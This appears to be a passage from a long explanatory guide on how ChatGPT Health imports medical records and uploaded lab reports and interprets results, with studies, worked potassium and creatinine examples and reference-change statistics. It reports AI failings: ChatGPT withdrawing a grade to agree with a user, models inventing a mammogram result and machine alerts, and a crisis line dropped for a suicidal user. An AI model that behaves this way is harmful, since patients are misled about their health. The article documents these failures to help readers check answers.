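OpenAI documents the parts users see: the sign-in and consent, the sync, a "Sync now" button that some accounts have, and a "Reconnect" button for when access has expired. It does not publish the technical sequence behind them, but its description is consistent with SMART on FHIR, the standard way for an outside app to get permission to read a US medical record. SMART on FHIR combines the FHIR format with OAuth 2.0, a protocol that lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password.

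In standard practice, the connection works like this:

1. The developer registers the app in advance and receives a client ID, which identifies the app to the provider's system.
2. When a patient picks a provider, the app looks up the address of that provider's FHIR server and finds the sign-in page from there.
3. The app sends the patient's browser to the sign-in page with its client ID and a list of scopes, which are the permissions it wants. The scope `patient/Observation.read`, for example, covers reading that patient's test results and vital signs.
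4. The patient signs in and approves. The provider's system sends the browser back to the app with a code that is valid only briefly.
5. The app exchanges the code for an access token, a long string of characters that works as a temporary key. It usually also receives a refresh token, which it can use later to get a new key.
6. The app requests the data one type at a time and includes the access token with each request.
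7. When the access token expires, often within an hour, the app uses the refresh token to get another. If the refresh token has also expired, or the patient has withdrawn permission, the patient must sign in again.

Pipeyard, a site with setup guides for developers, gives the same exchange of a code for a token in its entry on Epic.

In step 6, for example, the app can request all the lab results of patient 123 with `GET /Observation?patient=123&category=laboratory`. The server replies with one Observation, the FHIR resource for a lab result, for each test. Similar requests fetch prescriptions (MedicationRequest), diagnoses (Condition), and notes and letters (DocumentReference). A DocumentReference gives the date, author and type of a document, but the app must usually make another request to get the document itself.

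Because of the last step, a connection that worked in August may stop working by winter. Federal certification rules require refresh tokens to last at least three months for apps that can store a secret securely, but providers can set longer periods. After access expires, ChatGPT can still answer from data it has already synced, so a user who asks about "my latest cholesterol" might get an old result. OpenAI says ChatGPT can send an update when new records sync, which means it checks for them repeatedly, but OpenAI doesn't say how often.

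### Whether b.well still carries the data

In the January version, the company b.well handled the connection to providers. *Connecting Your Health Records Into ChatGPT*, by b.well's technology chief, Qureshi, said the company's network drew on more than 2.2 million US providers and over 300 health plans, with access through FHIR. ChatGPT could access data including lab and imaging reports, diagnoses, medications, immunizations, clinical notes, discharge summaries and care plans. An intermediary like b.well saves an app developer from dealing with every hospital separately. b.well says it also cleans and standardizes the data it collects.

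OpenAI's public documents don't show whether b.well still does this work. OpenAI's help page named the company in January, but the current version, the July launch post and the November privacy notice do not. The notice refers only to unnamed vendors and service providers, and OpenAI's promise of deletion on the help page now covers "OpenAI's systems" instead of b.well.

OpenAI may have replaced b.well with its own connections or, just as possibly, b.well still runs them and OpenAI has stopped naming it. OpenAI can build such connections, because its separate product for hospitals connects directly to Epic. According to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, a hospital enters the address of its FHIR server, and each clinician then signs in with an Epic account. The access is read-only, and clinicians have to reconnect when their sign-in expires. But that plugin lets clinicians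 read their patients' charts, so it doesn't show how patients' own connections work. For now, users can't tell from these documents which companies handle their records.

### What a synced record can lack or get wrong

The largest gap is records from providers that the user has not linked or cannot link. OpenAI's help page does not list the supported providers, so users have to search for theirs in ChatGPT, and they can ask OpenAI to add it if it is missing. Most adults with online records have more than one portal, so a single link often brings in only part of their history. If someone who has linked only a hospital asks whether they have ever had a thyroid test, "I don't see one" means only that the hospital has no record of one.

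Function Health is the only testing company that OpenAI names as a source. But blood test results from other commercial laboratories normally go to the doctor who ordered the test, so they should reach ChatGPT if the user has linked that doctor's practice.

Medication lists go out of date easily. OpenAI warns that a drug may stay on the list after the patient has stopped taking it. An EHR shows what clinicians prescribed, but often not whether the patient collected the drug or kept taking it. Vitamins and painkillers bought without a prescription may never appear. These errors and omissions can lead ChatGPT to misinterpret lab results. If the record still lists a blood pressure drug that raises potassium, ChatGPT may attribute a high potassium reading to that drug even though the patient stopped taking it months ago, and the real cause could go unexamined.

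Linking several providers can also produce duplicates. A family doctor might list lisinopril while a cardiologist lists Zestril, a brand name for the same drug. Unless the software or the model matches the two names, the patient will appear to take two blood pressure drugs. A blood test can also appear twice if the laboratory sent the result to both doctors, making one measurement look like two that agree. OpenAI does not say how it handles duplicates. It describes a review step where users can tidy up conditions and medications, but no such step for lab results.

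When a patient brings a paper report from another laboratory, or a clinic faxes one, staff often scan it and file it as a document. In FHIR, it then usually appears as a DocumentReference with a PDF attached, without an Observation that contains the value and unit, so an app that requests only lab Observations will miss it. If the app does fetch the PDF, software still has to read the page, with the same risks as for an uploaded photo. OpenAI does not document whether ChatGPT reads scanned attachments, so anyone with important older results on paper should check whether they appear among the synced records and upload them if they don't.

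### Uploading a document

Uploading a document doesn't require a portal account and works for a provider of any size in any country. The simplest option is usually to download the lab report from the portal as a PDF and attach it to a chat. Photos, screenshots and pasted text still work.

The iPhone app gained a scanner on 1 October, which can be used for paper reports of several pages. According to OpenAI's release notes, the user opens the camera in ChatGPT, taps the three-dot menu and selects "Scan". ChatGPT then combines the pages into a single PDF. This makes the user less likely to leave out a page, but they still have to check that every page is there. People on paid plans who keep their medical papers in Dropbox or Box can add them on the web without uploading them again.

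An uploaded report does not become part of the connected record. The charts and lab lists in the Health tab come from linked sources, and OpenAI describes no way to add values to them from an uploaded report. Files from the January version did not move to the new tab. They remain with the old chats in a separate project, and ChatGPT cannot use memories from that project to personalize conversations outside it.

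### How software reads a lab report

Pasted text is the easiest to read because the characters are exactly as copied, but it often loses its layout. A table row may become "Potassium 5.3 5.2 3.5–5.1 H", and without the column headings it is unclear whether 5.3 or 5.2 is the current result.

A PDF from a portal usually contains its text as characters too, along with their positions on the page. Software can extract the digits without error but may put them in the wrong order, particularly if the report has two columns or a test name runs over two lines. A scanned PDF looks the same on the screen but contains only images of the pages.

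There are two main ways to get text from an image. Traditional optical character recognition (OCR) finds the lines, identifies each character by its shape, and uses the spacing to assign entries to columns. Models such as those in ChatGPT can process the image directly. The software cuts the image into small patches and turns each into a list of numbers, which the model uses to generate its answer one piece of text at a time. Because the model can use the whole page at once, it handles odd layouts, creases and handwriting better than traditional OCR.

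However, the model also relies on what usually appears in that part of a document. If a digit is blurred, OCR may produce nonsense such as "S.3", which a reader will notice, while a model is more likely to write a normal-looking number. Software may also shrink a large photo before the model processes it, which can erase a decimal point that was clear on paper.

Small misreadings can change the meaning of a result completely, as these invented examples show:

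| Error | Printed on the report | What the model reads | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal point | TSH 0.45 mIU/L | 4.5 mIU/L | A thyroid result near the low end of the usual range moves to the high end or above it |
| Unit | Vitamin D 50 nmol/L | 50 ng/mL | A level at a common cut-off for deficiency (20 ng/mL) looks ample |
| Column | Creatinine 1.4 mg/dL now, 0.9 last year | 0.9 mg/dL now | A possible loss of kidney function disappears |

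All three wrong readings are plausible values, which makes them more dangerous than absurd ones. The model would probably catch a potassium of 5.3 misread as 53, since nobody could survive that level, but a thyroid value of 4.5 doesn't look like an error.

OpenAI's launch post and help pages give no error rate for reading uploaded lab reports. The Mount Sinai test of the January version can't supply one, because the researchers typed in their cases. A good overall rate would in any case be less reassuring than it sounds, since a long report gives the model many chances to go wrong. For 40 values and independent errors, the same calculation as for stray results on a long panel gives:

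| Values read correctly | Chance of at least one error in 40 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 33% |
| 99.5% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 4% |

These figures are calculated rather than measured. Real errors tend to cluster, because one bad photo can cause errors in a dozen values while a clean PDF causes none. So most reports will have fewer errors than the table shows, and a few will have many more.

A user can catch most misreadings by asking ChatGPT to list the test names, values, units, intervals and flags in a table before it explains anything, and then comparing the table with the original. If the report marks a result H but the value in ChatGPT's table lies within the interval, the model has misread the value, the interval or the flag. Checking values against flags won't reveal an error that leaves the value on the same side of the limit, so the most important numbers are still worth checking one by one.

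### Connected record or upload

| | Connected record | Uploaded document |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Often years of results, but only from linked providers | Only what the user adds, but from any provider |
| Structure | Most lab values arrive with their units and intervals in separate fields; notes arrive as text or files | The software has to work out the fields from the page |
| Effort | One sign-in per provider, a review of the lists, and a new sign-in when access expires | Little for one report, a lot for a long history |
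| Typical errors | Old medications, duplicates, missing scans, results that have not synced yet | Misread digits, units and columns, forgotten pages, missing background |

For a question about one recent report, uploading the original PDF is usually enough, and the user shares much less than by linking a full record. It helps to add details the report lacks, such as current medications and the reason for the test. Linking a record is more useful for someone with years of results, who would otherwise have to find and upload every report. It also avoids the risk of misread digits when results arrive as structured data, but ChatGPT may still interpret those results using an outdated medication list from the record.

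Many people with complicated histories will need to both link a record and upload documents. Someone might link the hospital where they get most of their care, then upload a letter from a specialist whose practice ChatGPT doesn't support. If the same blood test appears in the letter and the hospital's record, it helps to tell ChatGPT that they are the same result.

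## How the assistant explains a lab result

ChatGPT uses a language model to explain lab results from connected records or uploads. The explanation depends on which model is used and what other information it has about the patient. OpenAI replaced the models twice between the July launch and October, and it has published very little about how ChatGPT selects data from a record.

### From question to explanation

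A request about a connected result goes through four steps:

1. The user asks a question in a chat, or opens the Health tab and selects a lab result. Since 28 September, selecting a result has been enough to get an explanation without typing anything, sometimes with an interactive chart.
2. ChatGPT works out whether connected data would help and whether the permission setting allows it.
3. Software fetches data from the synced record and adds it to the model's context, which is all the text the model can draw on while it writes. The context also holds the user's question and the earlier messages in the chat.
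4. The model writes the explanation. If the user then corrects something or adds a detail, that message joins the context for the next answer.

OpenAI describes the third step only in general terms, saying that ChatGPT may use connected data "when relevant". It doesn't explain how ChatGPT decides what is relevant, how many years of results it searches, or whether it reads clinicians' notes. It also doesn't say whether the model receives each value with its reference interval and any comment from the laboratory, such as a warning about a damaged sample.

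Engineers can give the model the whole record, or they can have software search the record first and pass on only what seems to match the question. Sayres, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model whole records in a Google experiment, described in *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI*. The records averaged about 13,000 words of clinical notes, and the longest had 77,000. Searching first takes less computing power and leaves out a lot of irrelevant history, but it can also leave out something important. For example, a search for "potassium" might find every potassium result and miss the medication list. ChatGPT probably fetches a selection, because OpenAI's settings list Health among ChatGPT's plugins, the add-ons the model uses to request data from other services. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

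The January version sometimes failed at this step. In *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), a technology columnist who had connected medical records and the watch data reported that ChatGPT sometimes left recent blood tests out of its analysis, even though it had access to them. It also failed to retain the columnist's age and gender between conversations. OpenAI's Ashley Alexander said the feature had custom code that helped it organize health data and put it in context. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT might weigh the connected sources slightly differently in each conversation.

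In the current version, users can ask ChatGPT to list the results, dates and medications it used for an answer. The model generates that list too, so it could be wrong and is worth checking against the records in the Health tab.

### Which model writes the answer

The model depends on the user's plan and the date. These are the default models for chats, from OpenAI's launch post and OpenAI's release notes up to 30 October:

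| From | Free plan | Plus and Pro plans |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Week of 6 August | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol, updated version |
| 7–8 October | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol |

The cheapest paid plan, Go, has had the same models as the free plan since August. Pro users who choose the longest reasoning setting get GPT-6 Astra.

Until mid-September, ChatGPT could automatically switch Plus and Pro users from a quick answer to slower reasoning when a question seemed hard. OpenAI then removed the automatic switch, so these users now have to select longer reasoning themselves, which may be worthwhile for a long panel with several flags. GPT-6 can start answering before it has finished reasoning and add findings further down, so someone who reads only the opening lines could miss them.

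### A constructed example: potassium of 5.3

In this invented example, a 61-year-old woman who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure has a basic metabolic panel, a routine set of eight blood tests that covers salts, blood sugar and kidney function. Her potassium is 5.3 mmol/L, above the reference interval of 3.5–5.1, and the report marks it H for high. The other seven results are within their intervals. She feels well and asks ChatGPT whether she should worry.

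A sound answer would cover these points:

| Part of the answer | In this case | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What the test measures | The potassium in the blood, which nerves and muscles need, including the heart. The kidneys remove the excess. | The model's training |
| Distance from the interval | 0.2 mmol/L above the upper limit, a mild rise | Lab report |
| Related results | Normal creatinine and bicarbonate make kidney failure or a build-up of acid less likely | Lab report |
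| Harmless causes | Blood cells may have burst in the sample and leaked potassium | Laboratory's comment, if there is one, or a repeat test |
| Medications | Lisinopril can raise potassium, as can ibuprofen and salt substitutes | Medication list for lisinopril, the patient for the others |
| Urgency | Not usually an emergency at this level in someone who feels well | Lab report and the patient |
| Questions for the doctor | Was the sample damaged? Should I repeat the test, and when? Does my dose need to change? | All of the above |

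Damaged samples are a common cause of false high potassium readings. Red blood cells contain roughly 30 times as much potassium as the liquid around them, so even a small number of burst cells can push a normal result over the limit. Cells can burst if the blood passes through the needle too fast. Clenching the fist during the draw, or a long delay before the laboratory processes the tube, can also raise the reading. Laboratories often add a comment when they detect burst cells, but a patient who pastes only the potassium line into ChatGPT will leave out that comment.

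Lisinopril raises potassium because it lowers aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys excrete potassium. Her connected record probably lists lisinopril but not over-the-counter ibuprofen, and it is unlikely to mention a salt substitute, which usually contains potassium chloride. ChatGPT would have to ask about both ibuprofen and salt substitutes. It should also tell her not to stop taking lisinopril before talking to her doctor, because her blood pressure could rise.

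Hospitals commonly treat a potassium of 6.5 or more as an emergency. A lower reading can also be urgent if it has risen quickly, if the kidneys are failing, or if the patient has palpitations, muscle weakness or fainting. Dangerously high potassium can cause no symptoms, so feeling well is reassuring in this case mainly because the patient's reading of 5.3 is only slightly high.

The assistant could tell her only true things about potassium and still give a bad answer. If it says only that 5.3 is barely above normal, she might never repeat the test, and her potassium could keep rising. If it starts with cardiac arrest, she might go to the emergency department on a Saturday night.

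Doctors can disagree about which questions a patient should bring to an appointment. In *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data*, OpenAI's older GPT-4o used patients' records to write 60 questions about lab tests, and three clinicians judged them. One clinician considered all of the questions clinically valid, another 98%, and the third 61%.

### How much one flag means

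Patients often want an explanation to start by saying plainly whether the result is normal. One participant in a study covered by the review *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* wanted a note reading "normal/abnormal or something like that". The flag on a lab result already provides roughly this, but it is misleading on a long report.

Among healthy people who have 20 independent tests, about 36% have no flags, 38% have exactly one, 19% have two and 8% have three or more. A single flag is therefore the most likely outcome. Because 64% have at least one flag, an assistant that explained each flag as a possible disease would alarm most of its healthy users.

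The distance from the limit is more informative. If potassium in healthy people follows a bell curve, an interval of 3.5–5.1 implies an average of 4.3 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of about 0.41. A reading of 5.3 is then about 2.45 standard deviations above average, and about one healthy person in 140 would have a reading at least that high. Chance could therefore explain the woman's result, but lisinopril or a damaged sample is more likely. Almost no healthy person would have a true reading of 7.0.

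The reason for the test matters just as much. In an invented example, a blood test is high in 90% of people with a disease and 2.5% of healthy people. If a clinic tests 1,000 people at routine checkups and 20 have the disease, the test flags 18 sick people and about 25 healthy people as high (H). A person with a flag then has a 42% chance of having the disease. If the clinic tests only people with typical symptoms, and 300 in 1,000 are sick, the chance is 94%. The same calculation applies to real tests, so an assistant that sees only the value and the flag can't tell how worrying a result is.

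### When the interval doesn't fit the patient

Sometimes the printed interval is wrong for the person, so that a healthy result gets a flag or an unhealthy one doesn't:

| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Age | A mildly raised TSH, the hormone that controls the thyroid, is common in healthy people over 80 |
| Sex | A creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL is ordinary in a muscular man but above many laboratories' limit for women |
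| Pregnancy | Creatinine normally falls, so a reading of 1.0 mg/dL may get no flag and still suggest a kidney problem |
| Type of sample | Potassium is slightly higher in serum, the liquid left after blood clots, than in plasma from unclotted blood, because clotting releases some |
| Test maker | Results for troponin, a sign of heart damage, can't be compared between different makers' tests |

Laboratories usually know a patient's age and sex and print a suitable reference interval, but they often don't know that a patient is pregnant. A connected record could help if it includes the pregnancy and ChatGPT retrieves that information.

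In one example from the Google experiment, a question about the significance of a cholesterol of 223 mg/dL was paired with the record of a 30-year-old woman who was about six weeks pregnant. A general answer would compare 223 with the usual adult limit and perhaps mention statins. Someone who knew of the pregnancy would add that cholesterol normally rises in the later months and that doctors usually avoid statins until after the birth.

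### How accurately models interpret results

ChatGPT answered only 50.7% of 65 laboratory questions correctly in an early study described in *The application and challenges of ChatGPT in laboratory medicine*, but newer models do far better.

*Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1* (Ye, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used blood counts from patients at a hospital in Hangzhou, China. *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support* (Ulutaş and Pekmezci, 2026) used cases from a textbook for medical students and junior doctors. Both studies gave the models typed text, with no connection to a medical record, and asked for answers at a professional level.

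| | Ye and colleagues | Ulutaş and Pekmezci |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | GPT-5 | ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking |
| Cases | 100 | 100 |
| Graders | Four laboratory physicians | Two medical specialists |
| Correct main diagnosis | 93%, or 79% without the doctor's initial suspicion | 88% |
| Serious errors | 12 fabrications about machine alerts | Clearly unsafe or guideline-breaking advice in 2% of cases |

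The drop from 93% to 79% is the most useful result for patients. GPT-5 had the blood count, symptoms and examination findings in both conditions, and Ye and colleagues removed only the treating doctor's first guess. Patients who upload a report often don't know what their doctor suspects, so the 79% condition is closer to their situation.

The 12 fabrications matter less to patients because they concerned warnings that blood-counting machines send to laboratory staff. A more worrying error is that all three models in the study sometimes inferred a disease from a single result without considering the rest of the case. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they banned disclaimers and required the models to commit to the most probable answer.

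Neither study shows how often a model alarms healthy people. Ye and colleagues chose blood counts with characteristic abnormalities and excluded normal ones, so every patient in the test was sick. The textbook cases are also meant to teach students about disease, and nearly half of them were about tissue samples or infections. The models may also have been trained on the book. Two of 100 answers were unsafe, so the true rate for similar cases could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. Ulutaş and Pekmezci counted an answer as unsafe only if the problem was clear-cut, so a somewhat late referral might not have counted.

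Since July, Health has answered questions with models newer than GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. They are probably more accurate, as the HealthBench Professional scores suggest, but neither study tested them.

### What patients make of the explanations

The nearest published equivalent to selecting a result in Health is an assistant that Epic built into a test version of its MyChart portal. In the summer of 2025, 131 patients of UC San Diego Health tried it by opening one of their own results and asking questions, which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered. *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* (Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the patients gave the assistant 81 out of 100 for usability, and that 77% said they were very or extremely likely to use it again.

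The participants were volunteers with an average age of 60, and 82% had a college degree. The bigger limitation is that after some initial checks, nobody recorded the answers or systematically looked for mistakes in them. The study therefore shows that people liked the explanations, but not whether the explanations were correct.

Patients may not be able to tell which answers are more accurate. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbot answers to patient-style questions. The physicians saw clear differences between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and rated ChatGPT the most accurate and least harmful. The laypeople gave all three similarly good ratings. They also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians rated those answers more complete and accurate. The lay sample was tiny, and most of the ten were in their twenties.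 But this could be a problem for lab results, because an answer about potassium that covers sample damage, drugs and urgency is longer than one that just says not to worry.

Most experiments on whether AI explanations help readers have used scan reports, which are written in prose. RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports* describes a study in which ChatGPT rewrote three lung cancer screening reports in simpler language. The simpler versions improved understanding and reduced anxiety among 1,815 American adults, and people with lower health literacy benefited most. However, a radiologist had checked each version first, and ordinary ChatGPT users don't get that check.

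Without that check, errors go uncorrected. In a controlled trial in Munich, reported by The ASCO Post, a language model introduced clinically relevant errors when it simplified CT reports for cancer patients. In 108 of 118 responses in a smaller Colorado study, patients said ChatGPT's summaries made radiology reports clearer, but according to KFF Health News, the summaries sometimes gave a finding too much or too little weight, and a few responses indicated more confusion than before. Applied Radiology's *Stanford Tests AI Tool to Help Clinicians Explain Imaging and Lab Results* (2025) describes a Stanford Health Care pilot in which a model drafts the explanation of a lab result or scan, and a physician can edit it before sending it to the patient.

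Simpler wording may not always calm people, either. Radiologists have long assumed that patients are anxious because they don't understand the terminology, but *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports* notes that few randomized studies have tested this. A patient who understands a bad result may well be more frightened than before, and with good reason.

### How explanations go wrong

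False reassurance is the most dangerous failure because it gives the patient no reason to check. It can happen even when every statement is correct. One patient in the San Diego study had several colon polyps and asked the assistant how worried to be. The tissue from one polyp was benign, but the polyp was large enough to need continued monitoring. Tai-Seale and colleagues observed that this patient would have benefited from knowing what else to ask. A normal result can also distract from a more serious problem, as when ChatGPT Health stopped showing a suicidal patient the crisis line once the message included normal blood tests.

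When the columnist asked ChatGPT for a simple grade for heart health and longevity, it caused needless alarm by giving an F based on Apple Watch data. The columnist's doctor disagreed and said the risk of a heart attack was very low. ChatGPT had relied heavily on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, the most oxygen a body can use during exercise, although independent researchers have found that these estimates run about 13% low on average. After the columnist connected medical records, the grade rose to a D, still based largely on the watch even though ChatGPT now had blood pressure and cholesterol readings. When the columnist repeated the request, the grade ranged from F to B. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce swings that large.

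This is one person's experience with the first version, and asking for a letter grade is cruder than what most people would ask. Still, it is the only one of these tests that used OpenAI's health product with connected records. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the same product but typed in all the details themselves.

Missing context can cause either kind of error. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) includes an example from the researcher Bean in which two people described the same life-threatening condition to a chatbot. One said it was the worst headache they had ever had, and the chatbot sent them to the emergency room. The other left out that phrase, and the chatbot told them to take aspirin and stay home. A medical record would not have helped the second person because it doesn't show how a headache feels right now, so the assistant has to ask.

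The model may also agree with the user's theory. When the columnist asked whether heart health and longevity really deserved failing grades, ChatGPT replied "Short answer: no" and apologized for how harsh the grades had felt, though it had received no new data. The F was baseless in this case, but someone with a real problem could get ChatGPT to withdraw a justified warning the same way. In the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, a friend's remark that the symptoms were nothing serious also shifted some answers in borderline cases.

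In the blood count study, GPT-5 may have done better with the doctor's suspicion because it was useful evidence, or because the model tends to agree with whatever diagnosis it is given. The doctors' suspicions were probably right most of the time, in which case both explanations predict the same improvement. Researchers would have to include wrong suspicions on purpose to tell the two explanations apart. It is safer for a patient to ask what the result could mean before mentioning a theory, and then to ask what evidence there is against the theory.

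### Does a connected record make explanations better?

The Google experiment is the best evidence on this question. Sayres and colleagues matched 2,257 health questions with 1,945 real patient records with names removed. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash answered each question three times: without the record, with a summary of about 270 words of the patient's details, conditions and medications, and with the full clinical notes. Automatic raters scored all the answers, and clinicians scored a subset of 95.

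The clinicians found the answers much more helpful when the model had the record. On a scale from −1 to 1, average helpfulness was 0.13 without it, 0.53 with the summary and 0.49 with the full notes. They saw no significant improvement in safety or accuracy, partly because the general answers already scored well, with 0.90 for agreement with medical consensus, for example. The automatic raters, though, found small gains in safety and accuracy across the full set of questions.

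Using the record also introduced new errors. The most common were about time, such as treating a discontinued drug as current or relying on old lab values when newer ones were available. The automatic raters flagged such problems in 2.8% of answers with the summary and 5.7% of those with the full notes. In one answer, the model correctly found a patient's dose and frequency but multiplied them wrongly, overstating the daily total.

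Sometimes the model made up results. When a patient asked about a mammogram that wasn't in the record, the model responded that the result was missing if it had the full notes, but made one up if it had only the summary. This is a serious risk for any assistant that retrieves only part of a record, because a patient may ask about a result that hasn't synced yet.

A record can also limit which causes the model covers. When asked how to treat skin redness, the model covered only causes that fit the patient's known conditions and did not clearly advise seeing a doctor for a diagnosis. The clinicians flagged this as potentially harmful. In the potassium example, the equivalent mistake would be to attribute the result to lisinopril because it is on the list, without mentioning that the sample could be damaged.

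Connecting a record will probably make ChatGPT's explanations more useful, but the experiment gives little reason to expect them to be safer. The clinicians rated the short summary about as highly as the full notes, which suggests that an accurate list of conditions and medications provides much of the benefit. Correcting those lists in the Health tab probably improves answers more than connecting another ten years of notes would. However, the automatic raters preferred the full notes, and the sample of 95 was small.

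It is uncertain how far this applies to ChatGPT, because Sayres and colleagues tested a Google model and gave it notes as plain text instead of structured FHIR data. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the automatic rater checked each answer against the record and a second program rewrote any answer that failed. This removed 98% of the time errors and 89% of the answers with invented or misattributed details. The real improvement may be smaller, because they used the same rater to evaluate the answers before and after. OpenAI has not said whether ChatGPT checks its explanations against the record before showing them.

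## How it compares results over time

A connected record often holds years of results, so ChatGPT can compare a new value with the patient's own earlier ones as well as with the reference interval. But two results from the same healthy person nearly always differ a little, so it takes a person's judgment or a rule to determine whether the difference is meaningful.

### Charts, summaries and updates

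Since the July launch, users have been able to ask ChatGPT to compare a new result with earlier tests, and the Health tab has shown recent data and trends. On 28 September, OpenAI added explanations that it calls personalized summaries. These cover lab results, charts and other metrics, and for a lab result they can include how the value has changed over the years.

ChatGPT also sends proactive updates, which are messages the user didn't ask for. For example, according to OpenAI's current help page, it can send one when new medical records sync or when it detects a new health trend in data from Apple Health or Health Connect. The exact start date is uncertain, but the updates must have begun between 23 July, when the launch post didn't mention them, and late October, when a version of the help page described them. The release notes from mid-August to 30 October don't announce them.

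It is also unclear whether lab results can trigger a trend update. The help page mentions these updates only for phone and wearable data, while OpenAI's privacy notice of 19 November refers more broadly to a trend "in your data". Neither document gives the rule for detecting a trend, such as the number of readings, size of change or time period required. OpenAI doesn't explain how it draws the charts either. Software might plot the synced values directly, or the model might copy them into the chart and could copy one wrongly.

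### When a difference is real

Laboratory medicine has a standard answer to the question of how large a change must be. The reference change value is the smallest difference between two results that is unlikely to come from measurement error and normal bodily variation alone. It depends on two quantities, each a standard deviation expressed as a percentage of the average:

- Analytical variation (CVa) is the scatter a laboratory would get if it measured the same sample many times.
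- Within-person variation (CVi) is the natural movement of a substance around one person's usual level while their health stays the same.

The formula, at the usual 95% level, is:

reference change value = √2 × 1.96 × √(CVa² + CVi²)

The last part combines the two kinds of scatter for a single result. The √2 accounts for comparing two results, each with its own scatter, and the 1.96 is there because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean.

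For creatinine, CVa is commonly around 2% and CVi around 5%. The threshold is then 2.77 × √(4 + 25), or about 15%. The table applies these values to a person whose kidneys are stable and whose first result is 1.00 mg/dL:

| Second result (mg/dL) | Change | Chance of a difference at least this large, up or down |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 5% | 51% |
| 1.10 | 10% | 19% |
| 1.15 | 15% | 5% |
| 1.20 | 20% | 0.9% |

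A rise to 1.10 may well be noise, since about one stable person in five would show a difference of that size, but a rise to 1.20 probably isn't noise. Rounding can make small changes look larger, because a laboratory that rounds to one decimal place will report 1.04 and 1.06 as 1.0 and 1.1.

The 5% figure is well supported. Thöni, Keller and colleagues pooled 37 studies with 2,770 participants in *Biological variation and reference change value of the estimated glomerular filtration rate* (2022) and found a within-person variation of 5.2%, or 5.0% without the outliers. Combined with their laboratory's analytical variation of 1.1%, this gives a threshold of just under 15%.

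Analytical variation differs more from place to place. Ridzuan, Zamre and colleagues (2026), in *Analytical Imprecision and Reference Change Values for Longitudinal Monitoring*, used 22 months of quality-control data from 29 primary care laboratories in Malaysia. The typical creatinine threshold was 14–16%. But at low creatinine levels, a tenth of the analyzers had an analytical variation of about 6% or more, which raises the threshold to roughly 21% when combined with their figure for within-person variation. On those analyzers, even the rise from 1.00 to 1.20 is slightly below the threshold.

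The percentage change needed to exceed expected variation differs by test. Ridzuan and colleagues put the threshold at about 14% for glucose, 16–17% for total and HDL cholesterol, and 55% for triglycerides, a blood fat that varies widely from day to day. A rise in triglycerides from 120 to 170 (42%) is therefore within the expected variation, but a 42% rise in creatinine would need prompt attention.

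The simple formula also sets the same percentage limit for rises and falls, which isn't quite right for values that can't go below zero. *GFR estimation is complicated by a high incidence of non-steady-state serum creatinine* uses a logarithmic version and a within-person variation of 5.95% to set the limits at an 18% rise or a 15% fall. These limits represent the same change in opposite directions, since a value that rises 18%, from 1.00 to 1.18, must fall 15% to return to 1.00.

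All these thresholds are probably too low for routine tests. The studies behind them collected samples under standardized conditions, but Thöni and colleagues note that in everyday practice most of the variation arises before the sample reaches the analyzer. For example, a patient may have slept badly, drunk too little water or just exercised.

A change below the threshold can still be real. A patient with early kidney disease, for example, can easily have a real change of 10%. For 95% of stable people, the change stays below the threshold. Thöni and colleagues reverse this statistic when they write that a change below the threshold has a 95% probability of being due to biological variation. That probability depends on how common kidney disease is among those tested.

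### Seeing trends in noise and missing slow changes

An assistant that reads too much into small differences will often mistake chance for a trend. Suppose a person's true level is constant and the results vary only by chance. Three results can come in six equally likely orders. One rises throughout and another falls throughout, so a third of such series look like a steady trend. If the Health tab holds three results for each of 15 tests, about five of its charts will slope in one direction by chance. A narrow scale makes these slopes look steeper, since a line from 0.95 to 1.05 can run from the bottom of the screen to the top.

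Some charts also repeat the same information. Laboratories usually calculate the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), the standard figure for how well the kidneys filter blood, from creatinine, age and sex, so when creatinine rises, eGFR must fall. Citing both as separate signs of kidney trouble counts one measurement twice.

The opposite error is to miss a slow change because no single result stands out. In this invented series, a man has one test a year, and his laboratory's reference interval is 0.7–1.3 mg/dL:

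| Year | Creatinine (mg/dL) | Change from previous year | Change from first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.86 | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.93 | 8% | 16% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 8% | 25% |
| 5 | 1.08 | 8% | 35% |
| 6 | 1.16 | 7% | 45% |

No result is flagged and no yearly change comes near 15%, but by the sixth year his eGFR has dropped by about a third, using the formula that Thöni and colleagues used. Under the guideline they cite, a 25% drop counts as progression in people with kidney disease. An assistant that checks only the flag, or only the last two results, would call every test fine.

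Reference intervals are especially poor at catching a change in one patient's creatinine, because creatinine varies much more between people than within one person. *Routine serum creatinine measurements* gives 6.0% for the variation within a person and 14.7% between people, a ratio of about 0.4. According to Thöni and colleagues, population-based intervals work well when the ratio is above 1.4. For creatinine, the patient's own earlier results are a far better standard, and this is the best medical argument for connecting years of records.

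Comparing each result with a fixed baseline catches a slow rise. Ridzuan and colleagues illustrate this with a series of creatinine tests that cross the upper limit at the sixth visit and stay above it. But the baseline has to be fair. If ChatGPT picked the lowest of ten old results as the baseline, almost any new result would look like a rise. Averaging several early results is safer, and so is fitting a line through all the results.

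### Changes that come from the test

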